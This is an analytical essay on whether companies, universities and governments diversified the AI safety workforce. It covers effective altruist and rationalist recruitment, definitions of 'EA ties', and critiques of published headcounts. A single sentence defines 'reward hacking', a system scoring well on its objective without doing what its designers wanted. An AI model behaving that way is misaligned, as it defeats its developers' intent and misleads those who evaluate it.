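# Did direct hiring by AI companies, universities and governments diversify the AI safety workforce?

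## How the AI safety field recruited before 2023 and who began hiring afterwards

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test what AI models can do, try to make them behave as their developers intend, and study the computations inside them. Governance specialists work on laws, standards and company rules. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), writers disagree about the field's scope, and many use the term only for work on catastrophes, up to human extinction, while others include any accident or misuse. The profession is small, and McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted the equivalent of 604 full-time jobs in technical work in 2025.

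Until about 2022, much of the AI safety workforce came in through two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. People often claim that direct hiring by AI companies, universities and governments has since lowered the share of workers recruited by those communities.

### Effective altruism and the rationalists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose the causes and careers that do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded it around 2011. Its early members gave much of their attention to global poverty, but some took up longtermism, which they interpreted as putting the prevention of existential risks such as pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI ahead of short-term causes (Fortune, 2025).

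The rationalist community formed around a handful of blogs, above all LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, with help from probability theory and the psychology of bias, and they took up the risk from AI early. Yudkowsky had already set up the body that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Yudkowsky's work, and notes that many prominent researchers credit those writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a main funder of AI safety.)

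Almost nobody worked on AI safety before effective altruism existed. Global health and animal welfare, which effective altruists also support, already had large movements, and effective altruists are still a small part of both. In 2015, for example, an employer who wanted staff worried about the long-run dangers of AI had few places to look outside the two communities.

Before 2023, a few people entered AI safety through academia rather than through the field's own community. In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the philosophers' worries as five engineering problems. One was "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point where the philosophy became a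 technical agenda. Also in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists as a sign that the subject was becoming more mainstream. But the academic route was narrow. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe".

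### Ways into the field before 2023

A typical recruit had contact with the field before applying for a job. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, illustrate the path with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus society, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* there, finds the online forums, decides through their discussions to work on risks from AI, and takes a job at a technology company building language models. Because the student is a composite, the account is good evidence that these channels existed but doesn't show how many people used each.

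The field's recruitment channels included online forums, careers advice and conferences. LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, let newcomers read current research, comment on it and build a reputation without a degree or a publication. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, gives free guidance on which careers do the most good. Its advisers came to rank AI among the most pressing problems, and many readers who arrived with no particular cause in mind adopted that one. At the EA Global conferences, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, students could meet the people who did the hiring.

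Much of the money for the field's early recruitment came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2025) puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Its best-known student grants went to Stanford. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported more than $1.5 million for a campus initiative on existential risk, fellowships of up to $80,000 a year for student leaders, and nearly half a billion dollars for a "pipeline of talent".

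The last figure makes campus recruitment look far bigger than it was. The funder says that half a billion dollars was roughly its entire spending on AI over eight years, and that under 5 per cent of that, or less than $25 million, went to student groups, courses and the like. The $80,000 was a full-time annual rate for a student who took a year out to organise in an expensive city.

The AI safety field relied a good deal on personal acquaintance where other fields use formal recruitment. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that you can simply message someone you know, but you have to check a stranger from the internet. This kind of hiring perpetuates itself because people already in the field mostly know others who entered the same way, so outsiders can be rare even if nobody means to exclude them.

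### New employers after ChatGPT

Two events in November 2022 changed these conditions. On the 11th the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest benefactors, and the FTX Future Fund, which had spent that year giving grants to EA and longtermist projects, dissolved. The collapse reduced the funding of the community's recruitment channels and damaged their reputation. On the 30th OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave people who had never heard of those channels a reason to care about AI.

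Well-known machine learning researchers joined the public debate about AI risk in the first half of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio turned to safety research. Safety research became respectable in computer science departments and then fashionable. By late 2025, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was calling it a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students.

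DeepMind and OpenAI had already employed some safety researchers for years, and former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The scale and commercial setting of this hiring then changed. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind expanded their own teams. Pay also rose. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers at around $1 million a year, including equity. Pay that high attracts engineers regardless of their views on EA.

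Governments began hiring last and had the least to build on. In April 2023, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the same week, and Japan, Singapore and Canada followed in 2024. These bodies could recruit civil servants and engineers through state channels, but they also recruited from the old network. The American institute's head of safety is Paul Christiano, who earlier worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit closely tied to that network.

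### Two claims in one

The idea that the field had outgrown its origins appeared almost at once, well before there was any data. In September 2023, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) showed the overlap between the two in one diagram for the period until about 2022 and another for the period after the field's growth. Barnes asked readers not to take either too literally. One reader asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition. Another, David Manheim, argued that AI safety was no longer neglected and guessed that the British taskforce and related groups "must have hired a hundred people", but he did not say where those people had come from.

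The claim is that the community-recruited share of the workforce fell and that direct hiring caused the fall. The share could have fallen for other reasons.

Some invented numbers illustrate the descriptive part of the question. A field of 400 people includes 300 community recruits, or 75 per cent. Companies and governments then hire 600 more through ordinary applications and interviews. If 450 of the 600 first came to the subject through a student group, a forum or an EA careers adviser, the share is still 75 per cent, and direct hiring has not diversified the field. If only 200 did, the share drops to 50 per cent. Leaving departures aside, the share falls only when community recruits are a smaller proportion of the newcomers than of the people already there, which a headcount of company or government staff cannot show, however large it is.

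The community's own recruitment channels also grew as the new employers expanded. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. In September 2026 Kairos, an organisation that supports university AI safety groups, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. That is at least twice what the funder spent on all student activities in the eight years before the Stanford story. The total workforce has certainly grown, but the number of people recruited through the community has probably grown too.

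Even if a fall in the community's share of the workforce were measured, direct hiring might not be the cause. The collapse of FTX could have reduced the supply of community recruits. ChatGPT could have drawn outsiders to nonprofits as well as to the new employers, so the share would have fallen even without growth in company or government hiring. Early members could have left. People could also have begun to count more jobs as AI safety, such as those of engineers who filter harmful outputs, which would lower the share without anyone changing jobs. Crediting direct hiring requires an estimate of what the share would have been without it, and FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, both in November 2022, were too close together to separate their effects by date alone.

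### What people in the field wanted

Many leading effective altruists hoped that direct hiring by AI companies, universities and governments would diversify the AI safety workforce. Their hopes are documented in some detail, but they are not evidence of who works in the field.

In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run or fund effective altruism (EA) community-building organisations. Of several statements about AI safety, attendees agreed most strongly that the field needs far more people from outside EA, as global health and animal welfare already have. The year before, 41 invitees had already given that statement an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale. The 2024 attendees also favoured separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, and thought most outreach about AI safety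 should leave out EA ideas.

The survey is weak evidence. Only twenty-five people took it, they had half an hour for a long questionnaire, and the organisers had chosen that year's attendees with decisions about EA's brand and funding in mind. Some attendees may have wanted distance between EA and AI safety as much for EA's sake as for AI safety's. If the answers suggest anything about the field's composition, it is the opposite of the popular claim, since people who ask for many more outsiders presumably think there are too few, though that is also only an impression.

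AI safety specialists gave a similar answer with more reservations. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed 54 of them for the 2023 forum, and 19 replied. The respondents most wanted information security experts, followed by machine learning academics and promising PhD students, who are roughly the people companies and governments later tried to recruit. Most thought that EA-branded organisations wishing to contribute should drop the brand, but most also thought that engaging with EA generally improved a person's safety work. The organisers warned that they had reached experts whom experienced staff at their own organisation already knew, and such a sample would tend to favour EA.

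An argument about whether EA and AI safety should separate lay behind these questions. MacAskill argued in 2023 that AI safety had become big enough to need its own movement. He was mostly worried about EA, which he feared AI safety would "end up eating" because local groups found it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Barnes, in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, preferred that AI safety grow within machine learning communities while EA grew in other causes. Opponents replied that people who had come to AI safety through EA's principles should not have to leave EA to act on them, and that a split could reduce the variety of opinion on each side.

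By 2025 AI safety had partly separated from EA without anyone deciding that it should. MacAskill now described AI safety as a field with its own institutions, whose campus groups were often displacing EA groups. Yet the web director of 80,000 Hours, in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, still wanted the site to encourage readers to join the EA community, even though the organisation had made AI its focus. Some of the change was only in name. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes large numbers of former effective altruists who now identify solely as people working on AI safety, and, in an admittedly fictionalised anecdote, a local EA group that took a neutral name and kept much the same list of causes. Someone who found the field through EA in 2019 and dropped the label in 2024 was still recruited through the community. It is harder to classify a student who today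 joins a campus AI safety group that doesn't mention EA on its poster but is funded by Coefficient Giving.

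## Deciding who counts as community-recruited

To measure the community-recruited share, a researcher has to classify each person on a list of staff. The usual test is whether someone has "EA ties", but people use that phrase for at least five different things. *Elements of EA*, a post on the movement's forum, draws similar distinctions within EA identity. For example, someone can accept a moral duty to give away part of their income and still disagree with most EA philosophy.

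### Five meanings of "EA ties"

The strictest definition counts only people who call themselves effective altruists as having ties, but many people with a long history in the movement avoid the label. One contributor to *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?* was comfortable with "utilitarian" but found "effective altruist" self-aggrandising, since it is hard to know that one is altruistic, let alone effective. Others say they are "EA adjacent". *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a forum post, attributes this to the fallout from FTX's collapse, but one reader replied that the main reason was probably a wish to seem unbiased, since people will discount your prediction that the New York Yankees will win if you admit to being a fan. A survey's wording also affects the count, because more people will agree that they could loosely be described as an effective altruist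 than will say they identify as one.

Under a second meaning, based on entry route, a person has ties if the community brought them into AI safety work, whatever they think of the community now. The popular claim about direct hiring concerns this meaning.

"Community-recruited" may also mean sharing the community's values. Commenting on *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, calebp wrote that almost all the top contributors to shaping advanced AI seemed to have EA-type values, such as impartiality and attention to the scale of a problem, though some wouldn't identify as EA. David T replied that this depends on whose work counts as top-tier, and that anyone thinking of small institutes devoted to preventing "AI doom" should expect them to be full of people sympathetic to the movement that steers recruits there. Values are also hard to tie to one movement, since a public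 health official may be impartial and care about scale without ever having heard of EA.

Funding is easier to check, but it can misclassify people. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months and invited applications even from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics. A professor who won one of those grants would count as having EA ties even without earlier contact with the community, while a committed effective altruist on an AI company's payroll might not.

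The last meaning is membership of a social network. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. People can join such a network years after they start work, so the share of workers who belong to it can rise without any change in recruitment.

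An invented project with ten staff shows how far the meanings diverge.

| Staff | Label | Entry route | Values | Funding | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus-group recruit who calls herself an effective altruist | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| MATS graduate, once on an EA grant, who says "EA adjacent" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Former effective altruist who dropped the ideas and kept the friends | no | yes | no | no | yes |
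| Engineer who read about EA after starting the job, agreed with it and goes to meet-ups | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Security specialist with EA housemates and similar values | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Academic on a first grant from Coefficient Giving | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Civil servant on a posting | no | no | no | no | no |
| Three engineers with no contact | no | no | no | no | no |
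| Share of the ten | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

People who publish guesses seldom define who they are counting. Ben West, another commenter on the same post, had the impression that "EAs" usually made up less than 25 per cent of trust and safety teams at frontier AI companies, but more than 80 per cent of the scrappiest safety projects West had worked on. The contrast may well be real, but nobody can compare either figure with a survey of how people entered the field without knowing what West meant by "EAs".

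### A rule with three outcomes

To apply the entry-route meaning, a coder (the person who sorts the staff list) first finds the date of someone's first paid AI safety job, because nothing later can have led the person into the field. The coder then looks for evidence of what led to that job and records one of three outcomes.

- Community-recruited: evidence shows that EA or rationalist groups, writing, events, careers advice or programmes mainly brought the person into the work.
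- Not community-recruited: evidence shows that something else mainly did, such as a doctoral supervisor's project or an employer's decision to reassign staff.
- Unknown: the evidence is missing, too thin or contradictory.

"Mainly" calls for judgement. The best evidence is the person's own account in an interview, blog post or podcast. Failing that, a coder can use CVs, lists of past fellows on programme websites, funders' grant databases and forum posts under the person's real name. The coder can establish contact from these sources but has to infer influence, so it makes sense to require something sustained or selective, such as a fellowship, a research grant, a job at an EA organisation or time spent running a student group. Attending one conference or posting a few forum comments shouldn't be enough.

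The coder also needs a list, fixed in advance, of the organisations that count as part of the community. Some are hard to place, such as campus AI safety groups funded by Coefficient Giving, so it is better to count twice, once with a narrow list of openly EA or rationalist organisations and once with a wide list that adds the hard cases. If the community-recruited share falls on the narrow list but holds steady on the wide one, the community may have kept recruiting under other names.

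### Biographies that don't mention the community

Most staff biographies list degrees and employers but not the person's reason for taking up AI safety. A coder who finds no mention of EA or the rationalists should record "unknown", since people leave such ties out for many reasons.

Some of those reasons have become stronger over time. A commenter in *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, a forum thread about one researcher's relationship with the movement, guessed that the typical established safety researcher gains nothing by publicly calling themselves an effective altruist. In September 2026 the label also became a political liability. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that prominent figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism, and *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini,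 2026) reported that they accused it of promoting AI "doom". Someone who listed an EA student group on a CV in 2019 might reasonably have deleted it by now. Coders who treated every omission as a "no" would therefore find a falling community share even if recruitment hadn't changed.

Leaving the unknowns out of the calculation probably overstates the community's share. EA organisations have a reason to publish the stories of people they influenced, while hardly anyone writes up how a government department picked a civil servant for a posting. Suppose a coder finds 30 community recruits, 20 others and 50 unknowns among 100 staff. Counting the unknowns as outsiders gives a share of 30 per cent, and dropping them gives 60 per cent. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent.

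### The risks of labelling named people

A public list of community recruits could hurt the people on it. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a Stanford student newspaper, presents researchers, politicians and industry leaders as parts of a "sprawling network" behind a premeditated campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covers the Horizon Institute, whose first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy. Readers can easily apply the "Effective Altruism-linked" label to the nonprofit's fellows too, although a grant to the organisation that placed a fellow is no evidence of what that fellow believes.

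Recording how people entered the field is less intrusive than recording what they believe, but a hostile reader may not care about the difference. A careful study would therefore publish totals and keep names private. It would also merge very small teams, because a figure of 100 per cent for a team of three shows that all three members were community-recruited. Coders should not use leaked attendance lists or information about friendships, romantic partners or housemates, even where it would let them confidently classify someone they would otherwise code as unknown.

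If the codes are kept private, outsiders can't check them. Instead, two coders can work through the same list separately and report how often they disagreed, and the study can publish worked examples of people who have told their own stories in public.

### Hard cases

One such person is Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception and now runs it. According to a short account of his career, published alongside a survey of what influenced people's career choices, someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker. He paused the PhD, did MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo.

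The rule counts Hobbhahn as a community recruit, although his credentials resemble those of the machine learning researchers who supposedly reduced the community's share. The book alone would be weak evidence, since *Superintelligence* also reached plenty of readers outside the community and it isn't clear from the account who gave it to him. The grant and the fellowship make the case much stronger. His first paid safety job could be either the grant-funded research or Apollo, and MATS came before only Apollo, but he counts as a community recruit either way. Hobbhahn took his PhD because he already wanted to work on safety, so a PhD doesn't show that someone came from outside the community.

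The CV on Hobbhahn's website doesn't contain the words "effective altruism", but it lists the grant, MATS, AI Safety Camp and a reading group on advanced AI. A coder who knows the field would recognise these, but a search for the movement's name would miss them.

Ethan Perez, another safety researcher, also combined technical training with community advice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he was studying computer science when he came across the organisation's website, and he then read *Superintelligence* and received one-to-one advising from 80,000 Hours. The organisation benefits from stories like this one, which is a reason to prefer accounts that people write themselves.

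Moves between employers cause a different problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder after almost seven years, much of it spent researching AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's records would show a new hire in 2025, but for the entry-route share, a coder would need to know what first brought Carlsmith to AI risk, which happened by 2019 at the latest.

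In the forum thread *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, commenters disagreed about how much to infer from Hendrycks's dealings with 80,000 Hours and his EA funding. One said that many people who hate EA would happily take its money. Hendrycks replied that he had found the Bay Area EA community on AI risk "intellectually dissatisfying" since starting his PhD at Berkeley, and that he hoped AI safety would outgrow EA. He also called that community "the only game in town on AI risk for a long time". His reply is good evidence about whether the EA label fits him but little evidence of how he entered the field, so a coder with only this thread to go on should record "unknown".

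An engineer who joins a company's safety team because a former manager asked her to, then reads about EA a year later and becomes an enthusiast, isn't a community recruit. She would be one if the company had first hired her to work on advertising software and her reading had then prompted a transfer to the safety team, because her first safety job would have come after the reading.

A civil servant who moves from a transport ministry to a government AI institute isn't a community recruit if his department chose him in a reorganisation and he had never considered AI safety. If he volunteered, the posting shows how he got the job but not why he wanted it, so he counts as unknown without more evidence. The same goes for anyone who simply answered a job advert.

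A community recruit who has since left effective altruism still counts as community-recruited, even if she now thinks the movement is wrong about nearly everything. This would be the wrong choice for a study of present opinion, but reclassifying her here would make recruitment look more diverse when only her views had changed.

### Entry route and other kinds of diversity

People who want a more diverse AI safety workforce may mean diversity of discipline, gender, country or opinion. A change in how people enter the field doesn't necessarily change any of these.

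Gender is the clearest example. AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covered about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one among the researchers and about two to one among the effective altruists. A safety team that hired more widely from EA might therefore recruit more women than one that turned to another male-dominated engineering field. In response to the survey, MATS reported that its applicants went from 4.6 men per woman for its winter 2023–24 cohort to 2.6 for summer 2024. These figures cover only two rounds of applicants to one programme, but they show the gender balance shifting while the recruitment route stayed the same.

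Opinion varies within the community too. In AE Studio's survey, about 55 per cent of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 80 per cent of the effective altruists, who also put more weight on compassion than the researchers did. AE Studio had found nearly all of both groups through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so people with similar ties to the community still differed in outlook. But only six people across the two samples called themselves conservative.

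*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts the criticism that AI safety's links to EA and rationalism encouraged ideological homogeneity and shut out other voices. It also describes how the field has since broadened to include subjects such as technical governance and system safety. New subjects can bring in people from other disciplines, but existing staff can also take up those subjects themselves.

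The community-recruited share also doesn't measure how diverse the workforce is by country or discipline. If Japan's AI institute hired only members of a Tokyo EA group, the workforce would become more international, but its community-recruited share would rise. If an American company filled its safety team with people from outside the community, all from three machine learning departments, the share would fall, but the range of disciplines would narrow.

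## Counting the workforce and its sectors

Calculating the community-recruited share requires knowing how many people do AI safety work in total. The fullest public counts are Stephen McAleese's. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance, with two half-time researchers counting as one FTE. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the figures at about 600 and 500.

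Neither count covers how people entered the field. But McAleese published a staff estimate for nearly every organisation, so readers can sort the workforce by employer and see how much of the growth was at companies, universities and governments.

### How McAleese built the counts

For each count, McAleese listed organisations, guessed how many FTEs each one devoted to AI safety, and added up the guesses. For the 2022 guesses, McAleese used staff web pages, the author lists of safety publications and LinkedIn, and asked people who worked at the organisations. In 2025 McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data. McAleese told a reader who asked about the staff numbers that each was "an intuitive guess" based on the team page, LinkedIn and the organisation's output.

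The 2022 table gives a 95 per cent range for each guess. For Anthropic, the estimate is 15 and the range is 5 to 40. The three AI companies in the technical table have an estimated 55 FTEs in total, and their ranges add up to 15 to 150. That sum exaggerates the uncertainty a little, since the total would only reach either end if all three guesses were badly wrong in the same direction. Still, the 2025 figure for companies, 90, is well inside the 2022 range, so the two counts are not enough to show that company safety teams grew. The 2025 tables have no ranges.

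McAleese also used each list to estimate the field's past size. The 2022 model assumed that every organisation had grown linearly from zero staff at its founding to its current size. An exponential curve fitted to the results gave 28 per cent annual growth in technical researchers. The 2025 model assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, and gave annual growth of 21 per cent for technical FTEs and 24 per cent for technical organisations. A straight line fitted the non-technical results well, and McAleese estimated growth in non-technical work at roughly 30 per cent a year.

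Applying 2025 headcounts to earlier years overstates how large the workforce was. The model gives Google DeepMind, for instance, its current 30 safety researchers in every year back to 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people in total, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. It also overstates later years. The organisations that the 2025 table dates to 2022 or earlier have 386 technical FTEs in total, but McAleese had counted only 277 in 2022.

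The annual growth estimate of 21 per cent is probably too low, because the curve starts too high and so rises too slowly. The counts themselves rose from 277 to 604 in three years, or about 30 per cent a year. That is probably too high, because McAleese included more organisations in the second count, and some of them already existed in 2022.

### The workforce by employer

The table below sorts the staff in McAleese's tables by type of employer. It leaves out 25 technical FTEs at three organisations that had closed by 2025.

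| Employer | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 55 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Universities | 68 | 136 | 17 | 53 |
| Governments | 0 | 51 | 0 | 85 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and others | 74 | 327 | 39 | 331 |
| No listed organisation | 80 | – | 10 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

In the 2025 technical column, the company staff work at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5). The government figure is 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute and one at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The university figure covers 17 groups and individual academics, the largest being the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20. One of the 17 is a Harvard student team with five FTEs, a campus AI safety group whose members were arguably not hired by the university. Without it, the university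 figure is 131.

The other 327 technical FTEs are mostly at nonprofits and young companies. The largest are METR (31 FTEs) and Apollo Research (19), which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour; Apart Research (30), which runs short research events; Goodfire (29), an interpretability start-up; and MATS (20).

On the non-technical side, OpenAI and DeepMind have ten FTEs each. The university staff are at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (3), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20), and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (5). The 85 government FTEs are at the European AI Office (50), the UK institute (25) and its American counterpart (10). Two Chinese bodies with state ties would add 15 if they counted as government. McAleese's summary gives 49 non-technical organisations and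 500 FTEs, slightly more than the 45 and 489 in the published table.

These tables give little support to the popular claim's assumption that companies, universities and governments took in a growing share of the workforce. Their combined share of the technical workforce rose only from 44 per cent in 2022 to 46 per cent in 2025, and companies' own share fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. In non-technical work, governments went from employing nobody to employing 85 people, but the three sectors' combined share fell from 43 per cent to 32 per cent because nonprofits grew faster.

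The 2022 figures are hard to interpret because they include 80 technical researchers without a listed organisation. McAleese found them by taking the authors on the Alignment Forum and removing those who worked at an organisation already on the list. The remaining people, such as Marius Hobbhahn, included independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and students. Some were doing PhDs, so they arguably belonged in the university row. Moving any of them there would raise the three sectors' share in 2022, and moving more than a handful would turn the small rise by 2025 into a fall. The 2025 table has no equivalent row, although people still do independent research.

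Organisations founded in 2023 or later show a similar pattern. By the founding dates in the 2025 table, they employed 243 of the 604 technical FTEs, with 51 in governments and 179 in nonprofits and start-ups. Some of these start-ups may well hire engineers who have never heard of effective altruism, so their growth could still have diversified the field, but not through hiring by large AI companies, universities or governments.

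The result depends on the company figures, which are among the least reliable in the tables. If the four companies had 270 technical safety staff in 2025 instead of 90, the three sectors' share would be 58 per cent, a clear rise from 44 per cent in 2022.

### Errors in the company and university figures

Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One was surprised by the small numbers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. McAleese answered that the count covered only teams that, judging by their research agendas and publications, worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese accepted that the companies might also have many staff who work on safety some of the time, and that rapid growth could have made the estimates out of date.

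In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave her own rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She meant this as a criticism, but a large airliner seats around 300 people, more than three times McAleese's technical figure for the companies.

The non-technical company figures look less reliable. In 2022, McAleese estimated that OpenAI and DeepMind had ten non-technical staff each, and marked both guesses as low-confidence. The 2025 figures are the same even though both companies had grown a great deal, so McAleese probably carried the old guesses over. The table lists no non-technical staff for Anthropic. After a reader questioned which companies the lists included, McAleese promised to add more.

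University figures contain errors in both directions. The 2025 table lists ten FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there called that a major undercount and estimated 18. McAleese had given the centre 25 in 2022, so a reader comparing the tables would conclude that it had shrunk by more than half.

The estimate of 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre is probably too high. One of its staff said that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of those FTEs worked on the governance of highly advanced AI. The same person suspected that other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, were also overcounted. McAleese replied that the estimates were already meant to allow for this but that some might be too high, and offered to reduce the Leverhulme figure. Using six instead of 25 would cut the university total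 for non-technical work from 53 to 34.

Part of the apparent growth in non-technical work also comes from counting a wider range of work. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and explicitly excluded problems such as AI bias. The 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, at 15 FTEs each, which both focus largely on AI's present effects on society. The nearly sixfold increase from 86 to 489 therefore overstates growth in the kind of work counted in 2022.

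A clerical error had a smaller effect. The table originally listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether this was deliberate, McAleese said it was a mistake and agreed to remove the duplicate. The revised table lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs, and the total for active organisations fell from 620 to 604.

### People the lists are likely to miss

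The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected more fundamentally that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while many people elsewhere do safety work without calling it that. The researcher knew this was true of academic technical research and expected it to be true in other sectors. Some people at safety organisations don't work on safety, which would inflate the count, but the researcher thought the undercount was larger.

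McAleese "totally" agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who divides the week between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. The count would not include this researcher. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. In 2024, McAleese had already suspected that academic safety work was growing faster than new EA organisations.

The 2025 technical table also has a gap in Chinese research. It lists only one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten FTEs. The same critic noted that many others were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese asked for the names of missing organisations.

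Because of these omissions, dividing known community recruits by the listed workforce would tend to overstate the share recruited through the community. The people missing from the list probably came through the community less often than the people on it. A small nonprofit that recruits through LessWrong calls its work AI safety and appears in the community's directories, but a security engineer at an AI company, a professor who works on the robustness of neural networks, or a civil servant in a technology ministry may do relevant work under another name.

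But the lists miss some community recruits too. Readers named organisations that McAleese had never come across, and one thought there were dozens. Independent researchers, who made up much of the "no listed organisation" row in 2022, are almost absent from the 2025 table. So the bias probably favours the community, but the lists alone can't show by how much.

Other maps of the field have the same weakness. *Methodology*, which explains how a team compiled a 2025 review of technical safety research, lists among its sources every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI, and all papers by about 120 known safety researchers. The team also searched academic abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", which it describes as a competing term that academics use. The review could easily miss someone who uses none of these phrases. The team says the field is growing at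 around 20 per cent a year, close to McAleese's 21 per cent, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both looked in many of the same places.

Including more academics can greatly change the total. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated the technical workforce in three ways for 80,000 Hours. The public database AI Watch gave 196 FTEs, and a slightly adjusted version of McAleese's 2022 list gave 267. The third method, which also estimated how much academic research inside and outside computer science was relevant, gave 580, with a 90 per cent range of 125 to 1,848. Hilton combined the three with estimates for governance and estimated a total of about 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000.

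If academics account for the whole difference between 267 and 580, universities would have employed well over half of the technical workforce before ChatGPT, and the community's share would already have been much lower than is usually assumed. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that academics in neighbouring areas contributed at least as much to safety as effective altruism did, to within an order of magnitude, although it expressed low confidence in its exact estimates. A study that adds these academics to the latest count must also add their predecessors to the earlier one. Otherwise, the community's share will appear to fall only because the later count was broader.

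One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went upwards and inferred that the 2025 count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The suspicion is reasonable, but the revisions are poor evidence for that range. McAleese had found more organisations, but had also switched to the model that counts every organisation at its present size from the start, which automatically raises past figures.

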